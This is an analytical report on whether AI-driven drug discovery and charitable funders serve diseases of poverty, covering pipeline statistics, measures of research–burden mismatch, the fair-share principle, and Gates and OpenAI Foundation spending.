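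Cancer is also the largest part of the ordinary drug pipeline. It accounted for 9,036 of the 22,940 drugs in development at the start of 2026, or 39.4%, according to Citeline figures reported in BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* (2026). Its share was 26.8% in 2010 and peaked at 40.1% in January 2024, shortly after the period that Jayatunga and colleagues studied. Cancer also accounted for 38% of the trials that began in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Oncology innovation 2026 and beyond* (2026).

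AI-discovered drugs lean towards cancer by perhaps ten percentage points more than drugs in general. But with only 75 AI-discovered drugs, the margin of error on a share of one half is about 11 points either way, as large as the difference itself. The two counts are also hard to compare, because Citeline includes thousands of drugs that have not reached human trials and lists some drugs under more than one disease area. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that the label "AI-discovered" covers everything from drugs for which AI helped to find a starting molecule to drugs for which AI guided the whole discovery process, and that much of the data on results comes from the companies themselves.

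Nobody seems to have published a count of AI-discovered drugs in trials for diseases of poverty, but lists of individual drugs suggest there are very few. Of the 11 drugs from leading AI companies in a table by IntuitionLabs, seven are for cancers and none is for an infectious disease. Two of the companies in the table worked on infections but stopped. Generate:Biomedicines took an antibody against the covid-19 virus from computer to clinic in 17 months, then paused development as market conditions changed. Recursion dropped a drug for *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, when it cut back its pipeline in 2025. These are selected examples, and *From Lab to Clinic*, a 2025 review, lists infectious diseases among the areas where companies have applied AI. But some infectious diseases, such as covid-19, are not specifically diseases of the poor.

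Finding no antiparasitic drugs among the 117 drugs would reveal little about AI, because such drugs were already rare before AI companies joined the pipeline. They make up about 0.5% of the ordinary pipeline, so one would expect fewer than one among 117. Adding tuberculosis and other bacterial diseases of poverty would raise the expected number somewhat, but probably not enough to show whether AI companies neglect these diseases more than other companies do.

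Investment figures are slightly better evidence because they cover more projects. In 2023 the British medical foundation Wellcome commissioned a study of the field, *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery*, from the consultancy BCG. It found that over the previous five years, about 70% of private investment related to AI went to cancer, neurology and covid-19, and almost all private money for AI drug discovery went to rich countries and China. Wellcome attributes the concentration to commercial prospects. According to *Computer-aided drug discovery*, however, cancer predominates largely because scientists have plentiful data on the proteins that cancer drugs target, not because AI works better against cancer.

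These explanations are hard to separate, since the data are plentiful partly because earlier sales paid for them. It is also hard to tell whether AI influenced the choice of disease. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes how small drug companies use AI in the programmes that have reached trials. Most often they use it to design a molecule against a protein already known to be involved in a disease. Less often they use it to look for a new protein, and less often still to decide which disease or group of patients a drug should be for. In most of these programmes, then, people chose the disease before they used AI.

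A better test would compare the diseases chosen by young companies that use AI with those chosen by young companies that do not, because start-ups of any kind may prefer cancer, where trials can be short. Roland reports a similar comparison, but for success rates. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for similar programmes without AI, while the two groups did equally well in Phase 2.

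### How rentosertib came to treat lung scarring

Rentosertib is the best-known AI-discovered drug and one of the furthest advanced. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs for no known reason. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to PharmaVoice, and until 2025 US regulators had not approved a new drug for the disease in more than a decade.

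The drug blocks a protein called TNIK. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico's AI system picked out TNIK by analysing molecular data from the tissue of patients with the disease. A second system then generated and improved molecules that would block it. The process up to the choice of a molecule took about 18 months, instead of the usual four to five years. Insilico's own account, quoted by PharmaVoice, describes an "aging-informed AI workflow" that connected TNIK to scarring and inflammation. Both accounts explain how the company found the protein, but neither explains why it wanted a drug for this disease. If the system was analysing tissue from patients with lung fibrosis, someone had already chosen that disease.

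Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that rentosertib is being developed to treat, is commercially attractive to drug companies. It is rare but severe, it affects patients in countries with health insurance, and existing treatments leave room for a better one. In February 2023 the FDA gave rentosertib orphan status, which brings tax relief on trials and a period of protected sales if the drug is approved. Most importantly, trials can be quick, because doctors measure the disease by how much air a patient can breathe out, and this changes within months.

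Insilico's Phase 2a trial tested the drug in 71 patients in China for only 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after treatment, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising but imprecise, because the plausible range for the high-dose gain is 11 to 186 millilitres. Only 67% of the high-dose group completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. In July 2026 the company registered a Phase 3 trial with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment.

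This is not a criticism of rentosertib, whose patients badly need a better drug. A company could respond to their need because there was a market for the drug. Tuberculosis also leaves many survivors with scarred lungs, and Insilico's method could have started from their tissue instead if someone had collected the data and expected to be paid for the result.

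## Need, demand and the measurement of neglect

Campaigners describe both rare diseases and diseases with poor markets as neglected, because patients can be too few or too poor to attract research. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is rare but has a good market, while tuberculosis has a poor market despite being common.

Whether a rare disease or a disease of poverty is more neglected depends on the measure. Suppose a rare disease has 10,000 patients and a disease of poverty has 10 million, and every patient loses half a year of healthy life each year. Funders spend $50 million a year on research into the rare disease and $500 million on the disease of poverty. The rare disease gets a tenth as much money in total, but 100 times as much per patient and per year of healthy life lost.

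| | Rare disease | Disease of poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year | 5,000 DALYs | 5 million DALYs |
| Research money per patient | $5,000 | $50 |
| Research money per DALY | $10,000 | $100 |
| Years to pay for one $2.6 billion drug | 52 | about 5 |

The disease of poverty gets a hundredth as much money per DALY as the rare disease. But someone with the rare disease can fairly object that nobody is likely to develop a drug for it in their lifetime. In practice, drugs for rare diseases often cost less than average to develop because regulators accept smaller trials, but the cost does not fall in proportion to the number of patients.

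Most studies of neglect count DALYs, so they are much better at finding diseases of poverty than rare diseases. The DALY figures usually come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which groups rare diseases by the organ they affect. For example, it files Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease, under "other neurological disorders" (Wang 2026, *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*).

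### The 10/90 gap

According to the best-known statistic about neglect, 10% of the world's health research money goes to diseases that cause 90% of the disease burden. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, trace this "10/90 gap" to the Global Forum for Health Research, which coined the phrase in the 1990s. The numbers grew out of a 1990 report by an international panel, the Commission on Health Research for Development. The Commission estimated that about 5% of health research spending in 1986 went specifically to the health problems of developing countries, where 93% of the world's preventable loss of life occurred.

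The commission compared countries, but the later slogan is about diseases. People in poor countries also die of heart disease and cancer, and they can benefit from research that rich countries fund for their own patients. Any list of diseases that covers 90% of the world's burden has to include heart disease and cancer, which attract a lot of research funding. Schmallenbach and colleagues note that researchers dispute the basis of the figure but agree that many diseases with a heavy burden get too little attention. The Forum never had enough money for its role, and the body that absorbed it has since suspended its own work for lack of funds.

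### A measure of the mismatch

Schmallenbach and colleagues replaced the slogan with a yearly measurement. They compared the division of medical articles among diseases with the division of DALYs, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the share of the world's DALYs that disease x causes, q(x) is the share of research articles about x, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum over all diseases is zero if research matches burden exactly, and grows the further apart the two distributions are.

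Suppose there are only two diseases, which cause equal harm, and 90% of research goes to one of them. The research–burden divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

Now suppose the burden shifts, so that the well-studied disease causes 70% of the harm and the other causes 30%, while scientists go on exactly as before. The divergence becomes

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) = −0.18 + 0.33 = 0.15

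The mismatch has shrunk by 70% because the burden shifted, although nobody has changed what they study. If the burden had stayed at 50/50, scientists could have achieved nearly the same reduction by moving research from 90/10 to about 76/24. We cannot tell from the divergence alone whether the burden or the research changed.

The score also depends on which distribution is the reference. Schmallenbach and colleagues use burden, so the score rises sharply when diseases do great harm and get little research. With research as the reference, the same two situations would score 0.37 and 0.12.

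### Two decades of articles and disease

The study covers 6.7 million articles from 1999 to 2021. Because one article can concern several diseases, these produced 8.6 million links between an article and a disease, and the researchers sorted the links into 16 broad groups. They started with the 5,032 disease terms that librarians use to index PubMed, the main database of medical literature. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify whether each term belonged to each of 180 causes of ill health, about a million pairs. To check the results, two cardiologists sorted the heart-disease terms by hand. Measured against their sorting, the model classified 94.9% of articles correctly, compared with 67.0% for the older method based on international diagnostic codes.

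Over the whole period, cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases got more research than their burden would suggest, while cardiovascular diseases, respiratory infections and conditions of mothers and newborns got less. Diabetes and kidney diseases got research roughly in proportion to their burden, despite the large market for diabetes drugs. In general, the diseases that fall mainly on North America, Europe and Oceania got the most research relative to their burden. But cardiovascular disease also kills many well-insured people, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation.

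Between 1999 and 2019 the divergence fell by about half because the burden of disease in poorer countries came to look more like the burden in rich ones. Research shares hardly moved. When Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the divergence with the division of research frozen as it was in 1999 and only the burden changing, the result was almost identical to the real trend. When they froze the burden instead and let research change, the divergence did not fall at all.

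Falling burdens from infections, malnutrition and the deaths of mothers and newborns would alone have cut the 1999 divergence by about three quarters, but the growing burden of diseases such as heart disease added back about a quarter of it. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region that raised its relative research effort on respiratory and intestinal infections, malnutrition, and maternal and newborn conditions. Together, these caused more than half of its burden in 2019. In Central and Southern Asia, the burden of cardiovascular disease grew by nine percentage points more than the region's research on it.

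Because scientists may respond slowly, the researchers also compared the burden of disease in each year with research ten years later. They found no sign of a delayed response. The results were similar for basic and clinical research, and for articles with and without acknowledged funding. The exception was company-sponsored Phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually decide whether a drug wins approval. They matched the burden of disease less closely than other research did, and the gap closed more slowly. This fits the evidence from vaccines and Medicare that markets mainly affect the late stages of research.

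Earlier research did benefit the poor. It produced the vaccines and HIV drugs that helped to reduce the disease burden, and a constant share of a growing total can still mean many more articles. But the progress may be easy to lose. According to *Uneven And Fragile Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Cullinan, 2026), a new World Health Organization (WHO) report describes a similar decline in the burden of neglected tropical diseases but calls the trends "uneven and fragile".

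The figures also allow a test of the 10/90 gap. If 10% of research went to diseases with 90% of the burden, the divergence would be at least 1.76. It was 0.18 in 2021, after falling about 60% since 1999, so it must have been around 0.45 in 1999. Merging groups of diseases can never raise the divergence, so no combination of the 16 groups could have had 90% of the burden and only 10% of the articles in 1999. Funding may match burden less closely than articles do, and single diseases may be much worse off than their group. Still, 10/90 looks like a large exaggeration as a description of medical research in general.

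The sixteen groups are coarse. One combines respiratory infections, including covid-19, with tuberculosis. The group's share of global DALYs rose from about 8% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and its share of research articles rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%. Schmallenbach and colleagues take this as evidence that the research system can respond quickly to a new threat. However, this threat had reached rich countries. Most of the new articles were about covid-19, so the divergence fell without much new work on tuberculosis. Calculations with finer categories still support the study's main findings about the long-term trend.

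### The forecast, and what happens without American money

Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the divergence to stay roughly level for about ten years at best, then grow to 0.27 by 2050, 50% higher than in 2021. Declines in certain infections drove the earlier improvement, but those infections now account for less of the burden, so further declines will help less, and the burden of diseases such as heart disease continues to grow. The forecast extends recent research trends in a straight line and combines them with an existing forecast of disease burden.

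A second simulation removes American public money from research led by scientists outside the United States. If the money ended over the next five years, the divergence would be 0.25 instead of 0.20. After 20 years without it, the world would lose almost half of the past two decades' improvement. Sub-Saharan Africa is the most exposed region, because American public funds supported about 20% of the articles that its scientists led, and 41% of those on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections.

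The second result is easier to interpret. It mostly measures how much research now depends on one country, since the simulation deletes the American-funded articles and assumes that nobody else pays for the work. China, Britain, Canada and Australia already fund research on the most exposed diseases and could replace some of it, though a country that funds research at home may not fund it in Africa. The forecast for 2050 has weaker support, because it extends a trend from only four years, 2018 to 2021, which include the pandemic. It also leaves out AI, which could change both the amount of research and how it is divided among diseases.

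### How much money goes to neglected diseases

Counting articles gives a short case report the same weight as a trial with thousands of patients, and it misses much of the research companies do. The main source of data on research funding is G-FINDER, a yearly survey of organisations that fund or develop products for global health, with data going back to 2007. The research organisation Policy Cures founded the survey, and Impact Global Health now publishes it. The Gates Foundation has paid for it from the beginning.

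The G-FINDER survey counts spending on basic research as well as on new drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests and other products. Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026) lists the 23 diseases and groups of diseases that it classes as neglected, from malaria and tuberculosis to snakebite and scabies. G-FINDER's staff convert every amount funders report into dollars and adjust for inflation. Changes in which funders reply can look like changes in spending, but the largest funders usually reply and the staff follow up with those that do not.

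The world spent $4.17 billion on research into these diseases in 2023, nearly $650 million less than at the 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Spending had dropped by $350 million in 2022, largely because of inflation. *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026), a policy paper by the global health non-profit PATH and Impact Global Health, reports that it fell by almost another $97 million in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row. That implies spending of about $4.1 billion in 2024, or slightly more after allowing for inflation between the two surveys.

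Eli Lilly booked about as much in a single quarter of 2026 for research at the two companies it had bought.

The timing is bad, because many candidate products for neglected diseases are just reaching clinical trials, the expensive stage. Anderson reports that neglected-disease funding for product development partnerships, which run many of these trials, had already fallen for five years in a row to a record low in 2023.

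G-FINDER's list is a compromise. It includes HIV and hepatitis C, for which companies have earned billions of dollars in rich countries, and omits heart disease, which also does great harm in poor countries and gets less than its share of research. A narrower list can mislead in a different way, by exaggerating neglect. According to WHO's *Global Observatory on Health R&D*, less than 0.5% of health products are for neglected tropical diseases, a category that excludes malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. That is close to these diseases' share of harm, since WHO has estimated that they cause about 14 million DALYs a year, around half a percent of the world total.

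None of these totals shows how much money would be enough. Policy Cures' *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) acknowledges that no good measure of this exists, but argues that the world should spend more.

### The fair-share principle

Calling a disease neglected implies that it ought to get more research than it does. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that, leaving aside how tractable each disease is, research on it should be proportional to its share of the suffering caused by all diseases. Wang calls this the fair-share principle. Schmallenbach and colleagues rely on the same idea when they treat a divergence of zero as perfect alignment. Kitcher concluded that many diseases of the poor get about a hundredth of their fair share. He and James Flory also argued that individual scientists in rich countries have a duty to help correct this, for example by moving from arthritis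 to infectious diseases.

Suppose the world spends $200 billion a year on health research, which is probably too low. Malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8% of all DALYs in 2019, so if funding were in proportion to disease burden, their share would be $7.6 billion. That is nearly twice the $4.17 billion the world spends on research into all 23 neglected diseases. Since the $4.17 billion also covers HIV and many other diseases, malaria and tuberculosis must get well under half of their proportional share, though they are unlikely to get as little as a hundredth of it.

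Wang, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, agrees that poor people's diseases get too little research but rejects proportion as the ideal. Her first objection is that many small harms can add up to as much as fewer severe ones. Back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, almost as much as malaria and tuberculosis, because so many people have it. If the diseases were equally tractable, the fair-share principle would give them nearly equal research budgets, yet malaria kills children and back pain does not directly kill anyone. The philosopher Joseph Millum therefore proposes giving extra weight to the people who are worst off. This seems right to many people, but it doesn't settle how much extra weight to give.

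Another difficulty is the way statisticians assign DALYs. The Global Burden of Disease study attributes every death to exactly one cause, so when someone with both HIV and tuberculosis dies, the death counts only towards HIV. A funder who followed these figures would undervalue research on tuberculosis. The study also separates self-harm from the mental illnesses that often lead to it. In addition, some research applies to several diseases. A study of how to help people stop smoking could reduce lung cancer, throat cancer and heart disease, and if funders manage each disease separately, all of them might pay for it or none might.

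Wang's main objection is that the study records immediate causes of ill health, such as an infection or a damaged organ, and leaves out underlying causes such as poverty and lack of education. Matching research to these figures would favour laboratory science over public health research, which might do more to reduce inequality. Some of the listed causes also hardly belong in a medical budget. Road injuries would receive 2–3% of it, though safer roads and lower speed limits would prevent more of them than medical research could. Wang would add causes such as smoking and education to alternative versions of the study, so that funders could choose the one that suits their purpose. She would also group rare diseases separately. If many of them can be treated only through more biomedical research, that is a reason to give them more funding than their share of suffering would justify.

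These objections weaken the principle as an exact rule, but most do not help defend the present division of research. Giving priority to the most severely ill favours malaria over back pain. Counting tuberculosis in people with HIV raises tuberculosis's share, as does removing road injuries from the total. Research on the social causes of illness should mainly help disadvantaged people, although Wang points out that better-off smokers in rich countries tend to benefit more from programmes that help people quit. Only the argument for rare diseases clearly supports something companies already do.

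### When research should depart from proportion

A stronger reason for departing from fair shares is that research on some diseases achieves more than on others. Suppose disease C causes 80% of all suffering and disease D causes 20%, and that research spending R on a disease removes a fraction a√R of its burden, with the same diminishing returns as in the earlier example of two diseases. If B is the burden, an extra dollar relieves suffering in proportion to aB / √R. The best division makes this equal for both diseases, so

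R is proportional to (a × B)²

| Productivity of research on D | Best share for C | Best share for D |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on C | 94% | 6% |
| Twice as high | 80% | 20% |
| Four times as high | 50% | 50% |

Even if the diseases are equally tractable, the best division of spending isn't proportional to suffering, because a discovery about the more harmful disease helps more people. Fair shares are best only in special cases, such as the second row of the table, where D is twice as tractable. They are also best if the two diseases are equally tractable and returns diminish faster, so that each doubling of spending removes the same additional fraction of a disease's burden.

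Tractability can therefore justify very unequal spending, but it is much less clear that it explains the spending we have. Between 1999 and 2019, scientists learned to sequence genomes cheaply, to treat some cancers with the patient's own immune system and to cure hepatitis C. If funders followed scientific opportunity, one would expect the division of research among diseases to have changed noticeably, but Schmallenbach and colleagues found almost no change. Their broad disease groups could hide some shifts within cancer research, for example. The simplest explanation is inertia, since scientists take years to train and need a record in a field to win grants there.

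Estimates of the returns to research on neglected diseases are also evidence against the idea that these diseases are too difficult. Policy Cures put the benefit at over a hundred dollars for each dollar spent, and PATH now puts it at $405, with about 40.7 million lives saved between 2000 and 2040. Both organisations campaign for more funding, and their estimates differ widely, so neither figure can be trusted closely. The figures are also averages, which reveal little about what the next dollar would achieve. Still, even a tenth of the lower figure would be an excellent return. Justifying the present division of funding would require comparable estimates for diseases such as cancer, and those would have to be even higher.

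Existing knowledge is a harder case because it partly results from past funding. A funder with one grant to give this year may well achieve more in a well-studied field. But if every funder reasons this way every year, neglected fields never catch up. A funder who thinks in decades would pay to build up a field even while the early results are poor. Much of what is missing is trained people, since WHO counts 59 times more health researchers in high-income countries than in low-income ones. Wang notes that the fair-share principle doesn't settle how much of a budget should go to training scientists and building research capacity rather than to particular diseases.

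Spillovers, discoveries about one disease that help with another, are the best argument for not worrying too much about which disease a project targets. Eflornithine, the safer drug for sleeping sickness, began as a cancer drug. Its maker stopped production in 1995, and it became available again in 2001, after another company had started selling it in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. Patients in Africa benefited twice from research and demand elsewhere, but they went years without a reliable supply because production depended on what other customers would buy.

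Spillovers are most plausible in basic biology, where a discovery about how cells divide or how the immune system recognises an invader can matter for many diseases. They do less to justify the imbalance in late-stage trials, where company research matches the burden of disease least. A Phase 3 trial in cancer patients produces a lot of evidence about one drug, but very little that would help someone with sleeping sickness.

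## What foundations choose to fund

A company cannot expect to earn back the cost of a sleeping-sickness trial, so someone who doesn't need the money back has to pay for it. Foundations can do this because they have no shareholders or voters to satisfy. Several of the largest also name the health of poor people as their main purpose. According to the argument's third premise, they still don't make up the difference between need and demand. This could be because they have too little money, or because they spend it on whatever interests their founders.

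### One foundation's share

Charitable funders gave $929 million to research on neglected diseases in 2023, about 22% of the world total. The Gates Foundation gave $775 million of that, or 83%, according to Impact Global Health. Wellcome came second with about $110 million. The Gates share has grown partly because others have given less. Wellcome's funding was 26% below its 2020 peak, and Open Philanthropy, an American funder, had cut its funding by more than 90%.

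Only America's NIH gave more than the Gates Foundation, and together the two provided 62% of the money. This dependence is long-standing. Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors* quotes a researcher on an earlier edition of the same survey, who found that two donors had provided two-thirds of the funding over ten years.

A rough comparison using the survey's figures suggests that the foundation's funding for tuberculosis, malaria and HIV follows the burden of disease more closely than other funders' does. In 2023 it gave about $220 million to research on tuberculosis, $181 million to malaria and about $130 million to HIV. Malaria and tuberculosis cause similar numbers of DALYs, and the foundation funds them at similar levels. Funders as a whole gave most to HIV ($1,269 million), well ahead of tuberculosis ($806 million), although tuberculosis kills more people. But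 the three diseases receive about two-thirds of the foundation's money, roughly the same share as in the world total, so the foundation does little to shift funding towards the smaller neglected diseases.

The Gates Foundation is large enough to change a field by changing its priorities. Its funding for product development partnerships was almost three-quarters lower in 2023 than at its 2008 peak, even though its total spending on neglected-disease research was the highest since 2009. Much of the money now goes elsewhere, including $844 million committed to the foundation's own Gates Medical Research Institute. About $400 million of this should pay for the final trial of M72, which could be the first new tuberculosis vaccine in a century. An earlier trial found about 50% protection after three years, and the final one covers 60 sites in seven countries.

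This is a good use of money for people at risk of tuberculosis. It has also forced partnerships that planned around Gates grants to shrink or find other backers. Anderson reports that funders are now floating "natural selection" among non-profit developers, when few other donors could rescue a good one that lost out. Such decisions affect smaller fields more. In 2023 the foundation and the NIH each cut their spending on vaccines for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, by at least three-quarters. Some of these swings reflect grants paid mostly in their first year, but a laboratory that cannot tell in advance which swings are real cuts will find it hard to keep its staff.

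The Gates Foundation plans to spend about $9 billion a year, roughly 70% of it on global health, and to close in 2045 (Gates Foundation, 2026). Developing a drug or vaccine often takes more than a decade, so from the mid-2030s researchers will be starting projects that the foundation cannot fund to completion. Unless other funders step in, its closure will cut funding for research on neglected diseases by nearly a fifth.

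### The OpenAI Foundation's threshold

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company that makes ChatGPT, has enough money to become a second large funder. It has pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* sets out a plan to spend at least $1 billion in the first year, but that sum also has to cover jobs and community programmes. The announcement gives no timetable for the $25 billion and does not divide it between the two aims. If half went to disease over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, more than all charitable funders combined gave to neglected-disease research in 2023.

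The OpenAI Foundation chose to start its life sciences work with Alzheimer's disease, public health data, and diseases with high mortality or burden. Its job advertisement *Program Director, High-Burden Diseases* defines a high-burden disease as one that causes over 500,000 deaths a year, over 25 million disability-adjusted life years, or both, and that receives too little research because of a market failure. The advertisement gives tuberculosis, newborn mortality, stroke and hepatitis B as possible examples.

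Dividing 25 million DALYs by 500,000 deaths gives 50 years of healthy life lost per death. A disease will therefore reach the DALY limit first if it kills people with more than 50 years ahead of them, and the limit on deaths first if it kills mainly the old. If each newborn death counts as about 80 lost years, some 310,000 newborn deaths are enough to reach the DALY limit.

Tuberculosis causes more than twice the number of deaths required to qualify. Newborn mortality also qualifies easily, since about 2 million babies a year die in their first month of life.

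Sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease spread by sandflies) and rabies all fail. All three are neglected tropical diseases, which together cause only about 14 million DALYs a year, so separate figures for each aren't needed. None of them could cause 500,000 deaths a year either, unless its victims lost fewer than 28 years of life each, and these diseases kill many children and young adults.

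| | Yearly harm | Market failure in research | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.13 million deaths | Yes, most patients are poor | Yes |
| Newborn mortality | About 2 million deaths | Yes, most deaths are in poor countries | Yes |
| Sleeping sickness | Under 14 million DALYs | Yes, patients are poor and now few | No |
| Leishmaniasis | Under 14 million DALYs | Yes, most patients are poor | No |
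| Rabies | Under 14 million DALYs | Probably, though good vaccines exist | No |

Even if the foundation treated all the neglected tropical diseases as one, they would still fall 11 million DALYs short of the threshold. How the foundation groups diseases can strongly affect which ones qualify. Newborn mortality covers deaths in one age group from many causes, including premature birth and infection, and some of those causes might miss the threshold if the foundation tested them separately.

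There is a reasonable case for the threshold. In the earlier model of diminishing returns, an extra dollar relieves suffering in proportion to the burden divided by the square root of existing funding. Tuberculosis causes about 45 million DALYs a year and gets $806 million of research. Sleeping sickness gets $25 million and leishmaniasis $39 million, both record lows or close to them. For an extra dollar to do as much good there as in tuberculosis, sleeping sickness would have to cause about 8 million DALYs a year and leishmaniasis about 10 million. Together, that is more than the total for the whole group. So if all three diseases are equally tractable, a funder should prefer tuberculosis, even though the other two get far less money.

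Diseases are probably not equally tractable at every moment. When a promising drug needs only one more trial, a few tens of millions of dollars can be enough to finish it. A funding rule based only on disease burden would miss such opportunities, including the recent one to develop acoziborole, the single-dose cure for sleeping sickness. Burden can also be low because someone is paying to keep it low. Sleeping sickness had almost disappeared by the 1960s and returned after control programmes lapsed.

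The market-failure condition leaves the foundation more freedom than the numbers do, because staff will have to judge each case and two careful people could disagree. Stroke, one of the foundation's examples, affects many insured people in rich countries, so a company with a good new treatment could expect to sell it. The foundation might still have good reasons to include stroke, such as the length and difficulty of trials.

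The condition doesn't apply to the Alzheimer's programme, which is separate and came first. Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer's*, announced more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. That is more than the $64 million that all funders together spent on research into sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis in 2023. Alzheimer's does much more harm than either disease, but it already attracts commercial interest. Companies and others have tested over 100 drugs for it since 2000, and almost all failed or had unacceptable side effects.

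Trefethen, who runs the foundation's life-sciences work, says it chose Alzheimer's because the problem is large, the complexity of the disease suits AI, and success would be a clear test of what AI can do for health. The last two reasons are about AI and have little to do with need, and the foundation's wealth comes from a company that sells AI.

The funded work is more reassuring. Some of the money goes to projects that companies have reasons to fund, such as designing new drug molecules with AI. But the foundation is also paying for open datasets that any researcher can use, and for trials of treatments that are off-patent, such as the older shingles vaccine, or that nobody can profitably patent. Some evidence suggests these treatments might protect the brain, but no company would recover the cost of testing them. These datasets and trials fill gaps that companies leave in a disease they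 already work on.

The foundation's other $100 million project involves almost no research. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*, it aims to at least double the cure rate for hepatitis C in eight American states and localities within two years, starting with Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Drugs that cure the infection already exist, and the money will pay for finding patients and keeping them in care, partly with AI tools. The project will later expand to HIV prevention and curable cancers. It should do a lot of good for people the American health system has failed, but it doesn't change the direction of research.

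### A billion dollars for AI, mostly to deliver care

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced at least $1 billion for AI over two years. Bill Gates justified it with much the same argument that this report tests, that if left to the market, the best tools will go first to those who can pay. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives the planned split as 40% for education, 40% for health, 10% for farming and 10% for data, including datasets in languages that AI models handle badly.

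The health share covers research on new medicines, diagnostic tools, software that supports clinicians' decisions, and tools for the care of mothers and newborns. The foundation gave no figure for each, so the most that could go to discovering drugs and vaccines is the full $400 million over two years, and the real figure is probably much lower. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) gives examples of the health spending that are about care, such as a tool that checks clinicians' reports for symptoms they have overlooked. The foundation does have a research partnership with Anthropic, which aims to speed up vaccine development.

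An earlier project with OpenAI is entirely about delivering health care. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a $50 million pilot that will bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, or $50,000 per clinic, beginning in Rwanda. The AI is meant to cut paperwork, schedule appointments and help staff with diagnosis. About 70% of the cases that Rwanda's community health workers see are malaria, and the government wants tools to help them recognise it and predict outbreaks.

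Better delivery may well save more lives in the next few years than research would, particularly where a cheap treatment exists and people aren't getting it, but it does not change which new treatments will exist in 2040. Most of the $1 billion goes to lessons, clinics and farm advice, so most of it is not a correction to AI-accelerated science.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions cut from global health. Health aid from governments came to $17.6 billion in 2024, and OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) projects that it will fall by $5 billion to $8 billion by 2026. The health share of the Gates money is about $200 million a year, or 2.5–4% of that loss. AI could stretch the remaining budget, for example by helping nurses diagnose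 malaria faster, but the nurses would still need salaries and drugs to treat it.

Suzman also told Pollard that the AI programme was a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products. If that spending determines what AI does well, a foundation can adapt the results for poor users but has little other influence.

### Discretion and its costs

Foundations can act quickly. In 2023, when governments cut $103 million from neglected-disease research and companies cut $52 million, charitable funding rose by $125 million, nearly all of it from Gates, and covered most of the gap. Trefethen planned to settle the first Alzheimer's grants within a month. But foundations can also withdraw quickly, and the 2023 increase followed three years of falling Gates funding for neglected diseases.

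Foundations can also take risks, which Suzman calls one of philanthropy's "huge comparative advantages" (Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Gates Foundation CEO Mark Suzman on funding urgent needs*). HIV vaccines offer some support for this claim. After a late-stage candidate failed in two trials, companies halved their spending on HIV vaccines in 2023, while the Gates Foundation raised its own by 20%. The tuberculosis vaccine M72 carried a different sort of risk. The scientific evidence for it was already good, but a company would have feared the lack of paying customers. "TB gets ignored because it's only in poor countries," Gates told Fortune (2025). Tuberculosis also occurs in rich countries, but in too few patients to make much of a market.

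Foundations are also free to ignore the poor. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the richest charities in the world, owes its fortune to the company that makes Wegovy. When governments cut aid in 2025, the foundation said it had no plans to fill the gaps and would stay focused on conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, according to Fortune (2025). This choice may be defensible, since heart disease gets less research than its burden would suggest. Still, a foundation's interests often resemble the business behind its money, whether that is diabetes drugs or AI.

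The most common objection to philanthropic power is that nobody can vote the funders out. In 2022 the Gates Foundation committed $460 million to helping people in the United States escape poverty, aiming to improve the prospects of 50 million. It has since decided to end the programme, and it told Fortune that it had not assessed the results against that aim (*Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws*, 2026). A government department that ended a programme without assessing its results against its aim would face questions from legislators and auditors. Some of the foundation's work continues as a partnership to develop AI tools for frontline workers.

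The foundation's influence extends to the bodies that might judge it. It pays for the survey that tracks funding for neglected diseases, though the survey's staff have still reported in detail how far it has cut its support for partnerships. It has also become the largest funder of the World Health Organization. Suzman said on the podcast The Interview (*Mark Suzman, Gates Foundation*, 2026) that this "should be a major embarrassment to every country on this planet". He blames governments for giving so little, and he has a point, since the foundation's share rises whenever they cut their contributions.

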